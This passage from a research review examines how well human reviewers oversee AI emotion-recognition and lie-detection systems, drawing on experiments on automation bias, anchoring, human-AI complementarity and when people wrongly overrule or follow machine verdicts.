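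*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight by treating the machine's error as the thing to detect. A hit is now a wrong output that the reviewer catches, and a false alarm is a correct output that she rejects. The careful nurse catches 70% of the wrong alerts and rejects 20% of the right ones. Her d′ is again 1.4, and her c is 0.16, which indicates a slight reluctance to call the software wrong. The hurried nurse catches 14% and rejects 4%, which gives a c of 1.4. Automation bias could produce a c this high, but so could a shortage of time.

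The distinction helps a service choose a remedy. Warning nurses that most alerts are false will probably make them reject more alerts, but they need better evidence or more skill to reject the right ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about software design. People who used hypothesis-driven tools, which help users weigh possible answers instead of recommending one, kept roughly the criterion they had without AI. A comparison of overall performance could have hidden this.

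Langer and colleagues also want reviewers to catch unfair outputs, and point out that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. They consider inaccurate outputs more straightforward. With emotion readings, though, inaccuracy is difficult too, because nobody can count how many wrong readings reviewers catch without knowing which readings were wrong.

### How accurately people and machines read emotions

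Whether a person or a machine reads emotions better depends heavily on the task. Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, compared people with three Google Gemini models on recordings of actors. The best model was about as accurate as people on voices and somewhat less accurate on gestures. In *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*, a phone-based system did better than each of three human raters at reading people who had been asked to show particular emotions.

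| Task | People | Best machine tested |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in actors' voices (Piterman and colleagues) | 45% | 47% |
| Emotions in actors' gestures (Piterman and colleagues) | 77% | 71% |
| Frustration in a voice (*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*) | 65% | 50% |
| Emotions that people showed on request (*Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices*) | 59% | 68% |

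These percentages aren't comparable between rows. The frustration task had only two possible answers, so 50% is no better than chance, while 45% is respectable when there are many emotions to choose from. Piterman's study tested Gemini models from generations 1.5 and 2, and newer ones may do better.

The averages also hide the errors that matter most on a crisis line. The best Gemini model recognized positive emotions from gestures more often than people did (85% against 76%), but negative ones much less often (59% against 77%). None of the three models recognized "hurt" in any gesture. The best model and the human listeners were about equally good at recognizing negative emotions from voices.

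In the frustration study, the models' answers depended more on what speakers said than on how they said it. Frustrated wording raised the share of "frustrated" answers by 42 to 60 percentage points among the models, but by only 13 among people. A human listener could correct many of these errors, since a polite sentence in an exasperated voice is much less likely to mislead her.

Recent results for faces depend on how researchers question the model. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two experts agreed with each other at 0.468 for the five emotions they agreed on most, and at 0.202 for all 40. Eleven models averaged 0.425 on the five emotions when they wrote out their ratings. The researchers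 then asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability the model gave to "yes". This raised the average to 0.553, and every model agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did. Only one model significantly beat the average of three experts. The yes-or-no method helped much less on real photographs of posed expressions.

Models do worse on less tidy material. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the best general-purpose models labeled just over 60% of faces correctly, and about half on the more difficult collections. Most models recognized happiness more than 80% of the time, but almost all failed on contempt. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models, several of them small versions, on material with missing or degraded cues. The best scored 46.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines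 the share of cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. When the face was unclear, removing the sound lowered that model's score on a related measure by 12.5 points. A reviewer who can see, hear and question a person has a similar advantage over one who has only a picture.

Older comparisons show the same gap between laboratory and real-life conditions. In 2021, Küntzler and colleagues tested three commercial products, which correctly labeled 79% to 97% of posed faces but only 31% to 57% of the film stills they could process. The best product on the stills was about as good as people overall, but people were clearly better than all three at recognizing fear and anger. That best product recognized only 3% of the frightened faces in the stills, and another recognized none.

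Vendors may quote much higher figures. Published voice models often score above 90%, but Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that many may have learned to recognize particular speakers. Researchers commonly split recordings at random, so the same voices appear in both training and testing, but a caller to an advice line is nearly always a new speaker. Overall accuracy can also be misleading when some emotions are rare. In the spine-clinic study, one model scored 90.6% on one measure of accuracy and 24.2% on another. On the advice line, software that never raised an alert would be right about 99% of callers but miss everyone in distress.

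### Why agreement doesn't show what someone felt

Most of these figures measure agreement with an observer or with an actor's instructions. Observers can agree because they perceive distress correctly or because they share a mistaken idea of what it sounds like, and the agreement figure is the same in both cases. If ten listeners and the software all judge a man in acute distress to be calm because his voice is steady, they agree perfectly but are wrong. Hallmen and colleagues therefore describe their results as being about displayed expression, not feeling.

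Studies that ask people what they felt usually find a gap between their answers and the machine's reading. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a model described the emotions of people working with a robot. Its descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers but, in a second study, only 0.693 to what participants said they felt. Participants in the second study reported their feelings only after the task, so faulty memory could explain part of the drop.

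Fear may be especially easy to miss. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, more than 70% of the fear labels on customer-service messages came only from the person who wrote the message, not from any outside reader. A reviewer of those messages would probably have agreed with a system trained on the outside readers' labels, and both would have missed the customer's fear.

Language models also do worse when a person conceals a feeling. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) asked models about apparent and hidden emotions in Chinese scenarios. GPT-5 scored 66.9 on apparent emotions and 57.6 on hidden ones, and Claude scored 67.0 and 48.2. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled this as hurt, but the answer key listed dislike and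 dissatisfaction. A person wrote that answer key, so a test of hidden emotions can measure agreement with its author's opinion.

This affects the advice line calculation, which assumed that somebody knew which 100 callers were in acute distress. If the service counts callers as distressed only when two nurses agree that they are, it will miss those whose distress neither nurse can hear, and the reviewer's hit rate will look better than it is. What callers say when asked and what happens to them afterwards are better evidence, though neither is perfect.

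### When people and AI do better together

Experiments on other tasks give some idea of when a human check is likely to help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

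On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. For tasks that required choosing among fixed options, such as labeling an emotion, the shortfall was 0.27. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They recognized fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by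 accepting all of the AI's answers.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the pattern. A reviewer can improve on the machine only where she is right and it is wrong, and can do harm only in the reverse case. If errors are independent, the bird-watchers were right against a wrong AI in 0.81 × 0.27, or 22%, of cases, and wrong against a right AI in 0.19 × 0.73, or 14%. For the hotel reviews, the same calculation gives 15% and 33%. A reviewer has more chances to help than to harm exactly when she is more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only if she is good at judging when to defer to it. To improve on the machine with the hotel reviews, people would have had to reject its right answers less than half as often as its wrong ones.

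Berger and colleagues' later analysis of more than 41,000 decisions compared two methods. Having a person and the AI judge separately, with a second person to break ties, beat giving the person the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. Using Langer and colleagues' version of signal detection theory, the researchers suggest that people could not tell right advice from wrong well enough. Separate judgement takes a second person's time whenever the first disagrees with the AI, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases.

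The meta-analysis has limits as a guide to emotion sensing. Its results varied widely between experiments, and the experimenters chose the tasks, which may not resemble real work. The tasks on which people outperformed the AI also differed from the others in other ways, although the bird and hotel experiments held most of these factors constant. Finally, comparing a human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone requires knowing which one that is, and a health service that has never compared its nurses with its software doesn't know.

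If the pattern does carry over, a human check is likely to help with frustration in a voice or fear in a film still, where people beat the machines, but unlikely to help with posed faces, where the best software beat people. An advice-line nurse should be better placed than either comparison suggests, because she can ask the caller how he is, while the people in those studies could only watch or listen.

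## How seeing the machine's reading changes a reviewer's judgement

A nurse on the advice line usually sees the system's score before she hears the caller. If the score is 0.85, she may hear strain in a voice she would otherwise have thought was just tired.

Deferring to the software's score is different from hearing a caller differently because of it. A nurse who thinks a caller sounds fine but treats him as urgent because of the score still has her own opinion, and could act on it if her manager encouraged her to. If the score has changed how he sounds to her, she has no separate opinion to act on, and she will sincerely say that she listened to him and agreed with the score.

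Psychologists call one form of this effect anchoring. People who have seen a number tend to start from it and adjust too little, so someone who has just seen a high price for a car will value the car more highly than someone who has seen a low one. Words can similarly influence how people see faces. *Faces in Context*, a review of research on the perception of expressions, describes an experiment in which faces that were an equal blend of happiness and anger looked angrier to people who saw them with the word "angry". In *"Grumpy" or "furious"?*, Barker, Bidstrup and colleagues (2020) also found that the emotion word beside a face changed how people rated its expression. Neither study involved AI, but many machine readings are also emotion words.

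A machine's confidence score can change how a reviewer sees a face without changing the reviewer's decision. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 online participants a surveillance picture of a robber and three candidates supposedly found by a facial recognition program. All three were presumably innocent, and the researchers randomly assigned them confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the robber on a seven-point scale, and the average rating was 4.21 for the face with the highest confidence score, 3.58 for the next and 3.20 for the lowest. But when they had to pick out the robber, they chose the three about equally often.

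A choice among three faces is a cruder measure than a rating, so it may have missed a small effect. Most participants also did badly on a memory check about the candidates, which suggests they hadn't paid close attention. Still, an organization that monitored only its reviewers' decisions could overlook such a change in how the reviewers saw people.

### A drift towards the machine's answers

The most detailed experiments are by Glickman and Sharot, who trained a network on slightly biased judgements of faces and then studied people who worked with it. In the first stage, 50 people saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended sad and happy photographs in known proportions, so every array had a correct answer, which was "sad" for exactly half of them. The participants answered "sad" 53%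 of the time and were right 63% of the time. The network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new arrays as sad.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were so inconsistent. A model that can't predict an answer from the picture can still do slightly better by guessing whichever answer is more common. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels with 3% changed to "sad", its bias was 3 percentage points, but when they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it called every array sad. This matters for developers of emotion-sensing systems, whose human raters often disagree.

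Another 50 people judged 150 arrays alone, then 300 with the network in six blocks. In the trials with the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.7% of the trials in which the network disagreed, but in only 0.3% of those in which it agreed. In a separate experiment, people without a partner changed about 4% of their answers. Agreement from the network therefore seems to have discouraged people from reconsidering, which is a problem whenever the reviewer and the machine have made the same mistake.

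The participants' first answers changed too. Working alone, they had called 49.9% of arrays sad. When they worked with the network, this rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were applying it to new faces rather than copying its answers.

Glickman and Sharot ran three more versions of the experiment, each with 50 new people, to test whether the effect came from the network's answers or from the belief that an AI gave them. In one, the partner's answers came from people who had seen the first group's judgements. In the other two, the researchers misled participants about who their partner was.

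| Source of the partner's answers | What participants were told | Answers changed after a disagreement | "Sad" first answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No significant change |

Whether people switched after a disagreement depended mostly on the label. They switched about a third of the time when the answers were labelled as an AI's, even if the answers came from humans. The slower drift in their judgements depended on both the label and the answers, and was largest when a biased AI's answers were labelled as an AI's. The network was right about 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people who had trained it, so it was reasonable to give its answers some weight, but participants also took on its bias.

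Overall accuracy can stay almost the same despite a drift like this. Suppose a reviewer correctly judges 63% of the sad arrays and 63% of the happy ones. She then becomes more willing to say "sad", and does so 61.4% of the time, but remains just as good at telling the arrays apart. Signal detection theory implies that she will still be right about 62% of the time. But she will now call 49% of the happy arrays sad, up from 37%, and 26% of the sad ones happy, down from 37%. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy would see almost no change, although the reviewer would be misjudging different people.

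The drift gives some experimental support to Baum and Laux's concern that working with a system can shape how its overseer perceives danger.

### Accurate machines and unnoticed influence

Working with a machine can also improve a person's own judgement. In a second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Participants worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and one made errors in both directions. Participants again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's.

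With the accurate algorithm, the average error in people's own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies in which 50 people worked with only one algorithm for five blocks. People's judgement improves in this way only if the machine is right about what they are judging. The dot task had a correct answer, which the accurate algorithm gave, but a system trained on listeners' labels could lead a nurse to hear what those listeners heard, which may not be what callers feel.

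Participants also rated how much each algorithm had influenced them. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more than the biased one, but when the researchers put the effects on a common scale, the two had shifted their estimates equally. People were therefore worse at recognizing the harmful influence. This result comes from the dots task, and the researchers did not report a similar comparison for the faces. If it holds for faces too, asking nurses whether the scores affect them won't reveal much.

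The effect extends beyond faces and dots. Glickman and Sharot showed people AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that several experiments with different groups of adults replicated the finding that a biased AI amplifies a similar human bias. Those experiments used stereotypes about white men and women, so they support the general pattern but don't test emotion readings.

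### Skewed scores beside a video

An earlier set of experiments came closer to a reviewer's work, because participants watched one person at a time with a score on the screen. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (2022), Futami, Yanase and colleagues built a display that rated a person's emotion from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), and they deliberately skewed the scores. Japanese students watched a 30-second video without scores and rated the person's emotions, facial expressions, and words and actions from 1 to 10, then watched it again with the scores and repeated their ratings. In the first two experiments, half the students saw scores that were too low and the other half saw ones that were too high.

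| Person in the video | Students | Average emotion rating without scores | Scores displayed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician attacking an opponent | 44 | 3.2 | 0–10 or 40–60 | The two groups' ratings differed afterwards, but neither group had changed significantly |
| A runner pleased with his race | 36 | 8.4 | 40–60 or 90–100 | The groups differed afterwards; low scores significantly reduced ratings, but high ones did not significantly raise them |
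| A job interviewer with a neutral face | 17 | 4.6 | 90–100 only | Ratings rose significantly |

Futami and colleagues did not report standardized effect sizes, but their test statistics imply that the skewed scores accounted for roughly 2% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings of the politician and 11% for the runner. For the interviewer, the difference between the first and second viewings accounted for about 21%.

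The last figure is the largest but the least trustworthy. Everyone in that experiment saw flattering scores, so nobody can tell how much ratings would have risen just from students watching the video again. The analysis also seems to have treated each rating as coming from a different person, since it has 264 degrees of freedom for 44 students who each gave six ratings. That would make the differences between groups look more certain than they were. The experiment with the runner is the most convincing of the three because it had a comparison group and found both a change within one group and a difference between the two.

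When the students' ratings of a person's emotions changed, their ratings of what the person said and did tended to move in the same direction, although the words were the same at both viewings. This is worrying for the advice line because a nurse's main advantage over the software is that she can listen to what the caller says, and a score could influence how she interprets it. For example, "I'll manage" might sound like reassurance from a caller with a score of 0.3 and like despair from one with a score of 0.9.

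Futami and colleagues call the influence unconscious, but they didn't ask in their questionnaire whether students had noticed it. Some students may have changed their ratings deliberately, because they thought the software was more accurate than they were or because they guessed what the researchers expected.

### Correcting readings that are obviously wrong

People do not accept every reading they see. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 33 participants saw a model's real estimates of how engaged students looked in webcam recordings and could agree with them or correct them. Twenty-nine of them continued to two further conditions. In one, the researchers subtracted each estimate from 100, so that 90% engaged became 10%. In the other, they showed real estimates but told participants that the model had performed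 poorly in the past.

Participants mostly agreed with the real estimates and made large corrections to the reversed ones, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. The warning about poor performance also led to more and larger corrections than in the first condition (a difference of 0.55), even though the model was just as good. Reviewers' beliefs about a system can therefore affect their corrections almost as much as a severe fault in it.

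The reversed estimates were an easy test. Reversing a score changes it most when it is extreme, so a student who was plainly absorbed in a lesson received a score near zero, while a score of 50 stayed at 50. The experiment shows that people notice glaring errors, but not whether they would notice a score that was 15 points too high. Participants also seem to have gone through the conditions in the same order. If so, they had just seen a faulty model when the researchers told them about its poor record. And the study had no condition in which people rated the recordings without an estimate, so it can't show how much the real estimates influenced them.

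Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared people's labels with and without suggestions from GPT-4. They asked 410 online workers to label quotations from community discussions, mostly about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. One of the labels was "stress, fear and uncertainty". Five people judged each quotation, and the researchers kept a label if at least three had chosen it. The kept labels included only 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when workers could not see them, and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them.

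Workers who saw suggestions were no faster, but in the main experiment they were more confident and felt that they understood the task better. They did no worse on a few questions with fairly clear answers, so they hadn't stopped reading. Their judgements changed where several labels were plausible, as is usual with emotions. Unassisted workers applied one label, for people who based vaccination decisions on data, to 4 of 200 quotations, while a group who saw suggestions applied it to 19.

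This makes it risky to measure a system's accuracy against the judgements of reviewers who have seen its output. On a combined measure of how many labels it found and how many it got right, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels but 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. For "stress, fear and uncertainty", the score rose from 0.67 to 0.88. A health service that measured its software against notes written by nurses who had seen the software's scores would overestimate its accuracy in the same way. Retraining the software on those notes could then create the kind of loop that Glickman and Sharot describe.

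A second nurse can't independently confirm the first one's judgement if both have seen the system's score. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, all five unassisted workers agreed on only 8% of GPT-4's labels. When the screen highlighted the labels in advance, all five agreed on 38%.

People differ in how much a displayed answer affects them. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) gave people tables of emissions data that an AI had already labelled. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors. The AI's accuracy on the first three screens didn't affect what people did on the next seven. Reviewers' existing attitudes to the software may therefore affect their judgement, and seeing it make early mistakes won't necessarily make them more careful.

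### Professionals

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers, who have less knowledge than a nurse to check a displayed answer against. Research on other tasks suggests that expertise reduces the effect without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

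We can't tell from those figures whether the radiologists saw the images differently or trusted the product over their own eyes. A study of teachers, *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, offers a better clue. Teachers marked identical work with different reports from software that claims to detect AI-written text. They gave lower marks when the report estimated a high proportion of AI content, which could be a deliberate penalty for suspected cheating. But they also gave lower marks for language when the report highlighted ordinary sentences in red, even if the estimated AI content was low. That is harder to explain as a penalty, so the highlighting probably made the sentences look worse.

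Experience may not correct a false impression either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system classified some fictitious patients as especially sensitive to a treatment, and physicians then saw how each patient fared. The supposedly sensitive patients recovered at the same rate as the others, yet the physicians gave them the treatment more often and judged it more effective for them. The same thing happened when the treatment had no effect. A nurse who later learned what had happened to her callers might similarly notice the outcomes that fit their scores and overlook the rest.

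Stewart and Kukucka describe two studies of fingerprint examiners, whose work resembles reviewing emotion readings because a computer often proposes the possible matches. In one, researchers shuffled the computer's list. Examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. In the other, examiners reversed 17% of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

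None of these professionals was judging an emotion, a task on which people may trust machines less. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found that observers tended to see AI as more confident than people in visual detection tasks, but found no reliable difference when the task was to categorize emotions. This may be because people doubt that something without feelings can recognize them. However, any such doubt didn't stop Glickman and Sharot's participants, who judged arrays of faces, from deferring to an AI far more often than to a person.

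### From a short experiment to a year of shifts

In the experiments on faces and videos, participants judged photographs or recordings for a short time. Nobody's treatment depended on their answers, and a wrong answer lost them at most a small bonus. A nurse who knows that a mistake could leave a caller without help may listen more carefully. She may also follow the score more closely, because departing from it would be harder to defend if the caller came to harm. These experiments can't show which would happen, and they measured changes in judgement, not harm to the people judged.

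The effect may also fade. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasted once people stopped working with the network. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to classify fictitious tissue samples by color, with help from an AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample. Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy made more and more errors on these samples while it was advising them, but fewer after it was switched off. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people had kept making the AI's mistakes when they worked without it. A nurse whose software stays on never works without it, so for her it matters more whether the drift levels off, and six blocks of trials are too few to show that.

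Glickman and Sharot's participants also saw each array for only half a second and couldn't talk to the people pictured. The forensic research that Stewart and Kukucka review found that irrelevant information influences difficult judgements most, with larger effects for difficult fingerprints and incomplete bite marks. A nurse who has talked to a caller for ten minutes should therefore be less easily swayed than someone who glimpses 12 faces. She is likely to be most easily swayed when a caller is calm, vague and brief, because she then has little to go on except the score.

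The experiment also used an artificial mix, in which half of the arrays were sad, whereas very few callers on the advice line are in acute distress. After months of false alarms, a nurse might learn to discount high scores instead of being swayed by them.

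## Whether people overrule the machine in experiments

People who see a machine's answer tend to shift their own towards it, but they also reject many of its answers outright. In experiments on lie detection, face matching and hiring, participants often overruled the machine when it was right and let its answer stand when it was wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the term "detrimental override" for replacing the machine's right answer with a wrong one, and "corrective override" for replacing its wrong answer with a right one. "Detrimental adherence" means following the machine when it is wrong.

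### Overruling a lie detector

Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, asked people online to describe their most important plan outside work for the coming week. Some told the truth, while others had to present a stranger's plan as their own. The researchers kept statements from 1,640 people and used four-fifths of the statements to train a program to detect the lies from the kinds of words each writer chose. The program was right 69% of the time on the remaining fifth.

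Another 586 people then judged 325 of the remaining statements and earned a bonus for each right answer. One group saw a slider, from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), preset to the program's estimate, and could move it as far as they liked. A second group could move it by at most ten points, and a comparison group saw no estimate. About three people in each group rated each statement, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

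| | Lies identified | Truthful statements identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 76% | 60% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 78% | 50% |
| People who could overrule the program | 25% | 76% | 51% |
| People who could adjust its estimate by ten points | 60% | 74% | 67% |

Accuracy fell back to chance when people could overrule the program. Their verdicts agreed with the program's on 47% of statements, the same share as among people who never saw its estimates. They reversed 114 of its 215 right verdicts (53%) and 51 of its 95 wrong ones (54%), so they spotted its mistakes about as well as they would have by guessing.

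It was reasonable to expect people to help, because they can notice errors that a program that counts words would miss. Kleinberg and Verschuere give the example of a traveller who says he will take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, when a person may know that the Underground doesn't go there. In the experiment, though, each statement was about a different stranger's plans, and the judges may have known too little about them to spot such errors.

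Kleinberg and Verschuere blame truth bias for the result. Most changes moved the slider towards "truthful", whether or not the statement was true. According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what they hear until something, such as a contradiction, makes them suspicious. In ordinary life they are usually right to do so, because most people seldom lie. But about half of the statements in the experiment were lies, and the judges missed three-quarters of them.

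Truth bias explains the direction of the overrides better than it explains the loss of accuracy. In signal detection theory, d′ measures the ability to tell lies from truths, and c measures bias towards one answer. The program had a d′ of 0.96 and a slight bias towards "lie" (c = −0.23), while the people who could overrule it had a d′ of 0.03 and a strong bias towards "truth" (c = 0.69). With the program's d′ and their own bias, they would still have been right about 65% of the time, so most of the lost accuracy came from disregarding what the program had detected.

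People did not help even on the 180 statements that the program rated close to the middle of the scale, between 40 and 60. The program was right on 62% of these, and the people who could overrule it were right on 55%. The ten-point limit prevented most of the harm, mainly because it stopped people from reversing verdicts that weren't close to the middle. Even with the limit, people corrected 23 wrong verdicts but made 28 right ones wrong.

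### Confident accusations

Kleinberg and Verschuere did not tell the judges how accurate their program was. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested whether people would use a lie detector better if they knew its accuracy and the confidence level of each verdict. The 373 participants each read ten statements about surgery, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Each statement came with a reason the writer might have lied, such as getting more money from an insurer.

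Participants also saw verdicts presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had made these up so that 54% were right for some participants and 89% for others, and they told participants which figure applied. Each verdict appeared on a scale from −50 (a lie) to 50 (the truth). Its distance from zero showed the system's supposed confidence, in five levels from "indecisive" (under 10) to "very confident" (40 or more). Participants answered on the same scale.

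People disagreed most with the accurate system when it confidently called a statement a lie, although the researchers had expected them to accept its verdicts more readily when it was confident. When either system called a statement a lie, people's average answer was 19 points closer to "truth" than the system's, compared with only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called a statement true.

Participants seem to have resisted accusations of lying in particular. Their answers departed further from the system's verdict as its confidence rose when the verdict was "lie", but not significantly so when it was "truth". The larger departures from confident accusations don't by themselves prove that confidence puts people off, because someone who ignored the system and always answered near the middle of the scale would also end up further from a verdict of −45 than from one of −5. But that person would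 end up just as far from an equally confident verdict of "truth", and participants did not.

Loconte and colleagues measured the effect on lie detection using the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of lies a judge would catch against the share of truthful statements the judge would wrongly call lies, for every possible cut-off between "truth" and "lie" ratings. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen truthful statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers every cut-off, a judge's score doesn't drop just because the judge is reluctant to say "lie".

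The more accurate system had an AUC of 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts had an AUC of only 0.76. The chance of rating a truthful statement as more suspicious than a lie thus rose from 10% to 24%. Participants must have ranked the statements differently from the system, because toning down every verdict by the same proportion would have kept the order, and therefore the AUC, the same. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, the AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.49 when people could overrule the program.

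Nor did people rescue the poor system. Its AUC was 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, a difference that could easily be chance.

Loconte and colleagues recruited 493 people and excluded 120, nearly all for failing attention checks. Among the remaining 373, how people responded to the system's confidence in its accusations depended on its accuracy. This result disappeared when the researchers included all 493 people, so it is uncertain whether better accuracy makes people more willing to accept a confident accusation. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers and were not told what would happen to a writer they called a liar.

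### People who ask for the verdict

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) compared people who were shown a machine's verdict whether they wanted it or not with people who chose to see one. The 2,040 participants each judged one written statement about somebody's weekend plans and earned £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. The algorithm was right 67% of the time, catching 81% of lies but recognizing only 53% of truthful statements.

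| | Followed a verdict of "truth" | Followed a verdict of "lie" |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the verdict automatically | 87% | 40% |
| People who paid £0.05 to see it | 94% | 85% |

People who worked without the lie-detection algorithm called only 19% of the writers liars. Those who were shown its verdicts automatically accepted most of the "honest" verdicts but rejected most of the "liar" verdicts. When seeing the verdict was optional, about a third of people paid for it, and they accepted "liar" verdicts more than twice as often as those who were shown them automatically.

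To test whether the people who paid were more suspicious to begin with, the researchers offered the verdict to another group, then withheld it and refunded the money. Those who had asked for it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% for those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who asked for the verdict and received it accused 58%, so the verdict itself seems to have made them more willing to accuse.

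The 40% figure for people who saw the verdict automatically may be an average of two different groups. Suppose 31% of them would have paid for the verdict and would follow 85% of its accusations, while the other 69% ignore it and accuse a fifth of all writers, as people do without an algorithm. Together they would agree with 0.31 × 85% + 0.69 × 20%, or about 40%, of the accusations, which matches the observed figure. Von Schenk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the overall accusation rates. If they are right, a workplace where staff override 60% of accusations could consist of some people who accept most accusations and others who ignore the verdict. A manager who saw only the overall rate might wrongly think that each person was weighing the evidence.

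In one of the face-matching experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), participants also agreed with an AI system's answer more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. They asked in 27% of cases, and the researchers suggest that they did so when they were unsure. A reviewer who asks for a reading only in difficult cases may therefore see it when she is least able to tell that it is wrong.

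### Errors that people let stand

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested whether reviewers who overrule a machine too much at least catch its obvious mistakes. Participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person or two different people. They judged 84 pairs alone, then 84 more with answers from a simulated facial recognition system.

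In the last of five experiments, the system was right about 76 of the 84 pairs, and participants knew its accuracy. For one group, the researchers placed all of the system's eight errors on the pairs that people find easiest, each of which at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. The researchers predicted that people would fix these errors, accept the other answers and so beat the system. Participants improved from 75% correct without help to 83% with it, but the system alone was right 90.5% of the time. On the easy pairs, people did worse when the system gave a wrong answer than when they had no help.

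The participants who let some of the system's errors stand must also have overruled its right answers on other pairs. Their score of 83% means about 14 wrong answers out of 84. Even if they had let all eight of the system's errors stand, they would still have had to change about six of its right answers to reach 14.

In one experiment by Kokje and colleagues, an AI system's answer appeared beside each pair of faces and was right 92.5% of the time. Based on their figures, participants rejected a right answer in 5.6% of all decisions and accepted a wrong one in 2.1%.

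| | Right answers overruled | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detection, free to overrule (Kleinberg and Verschuere) | 53% | 46% |
| Lie detection, changes of up to ten points (Kleinberg and Verschuere) | 13% | 77% |
| Face matching (Kokje and colleagues) | 6% | 28% |

Restricting overrides in the lie-detection experiment reduced one type of mistake but increased the other. The face-matching participants were much more selective about overruling the system, probably because they could check its answers by looking at the faces. They corrected 72% of its errors and wrongly overruled only 6% of its right answers. Yet they were right about 92.3% of the time, slightly less often than the system alone, because the system was right so often that those 6% outnumbered the errors they corrected.

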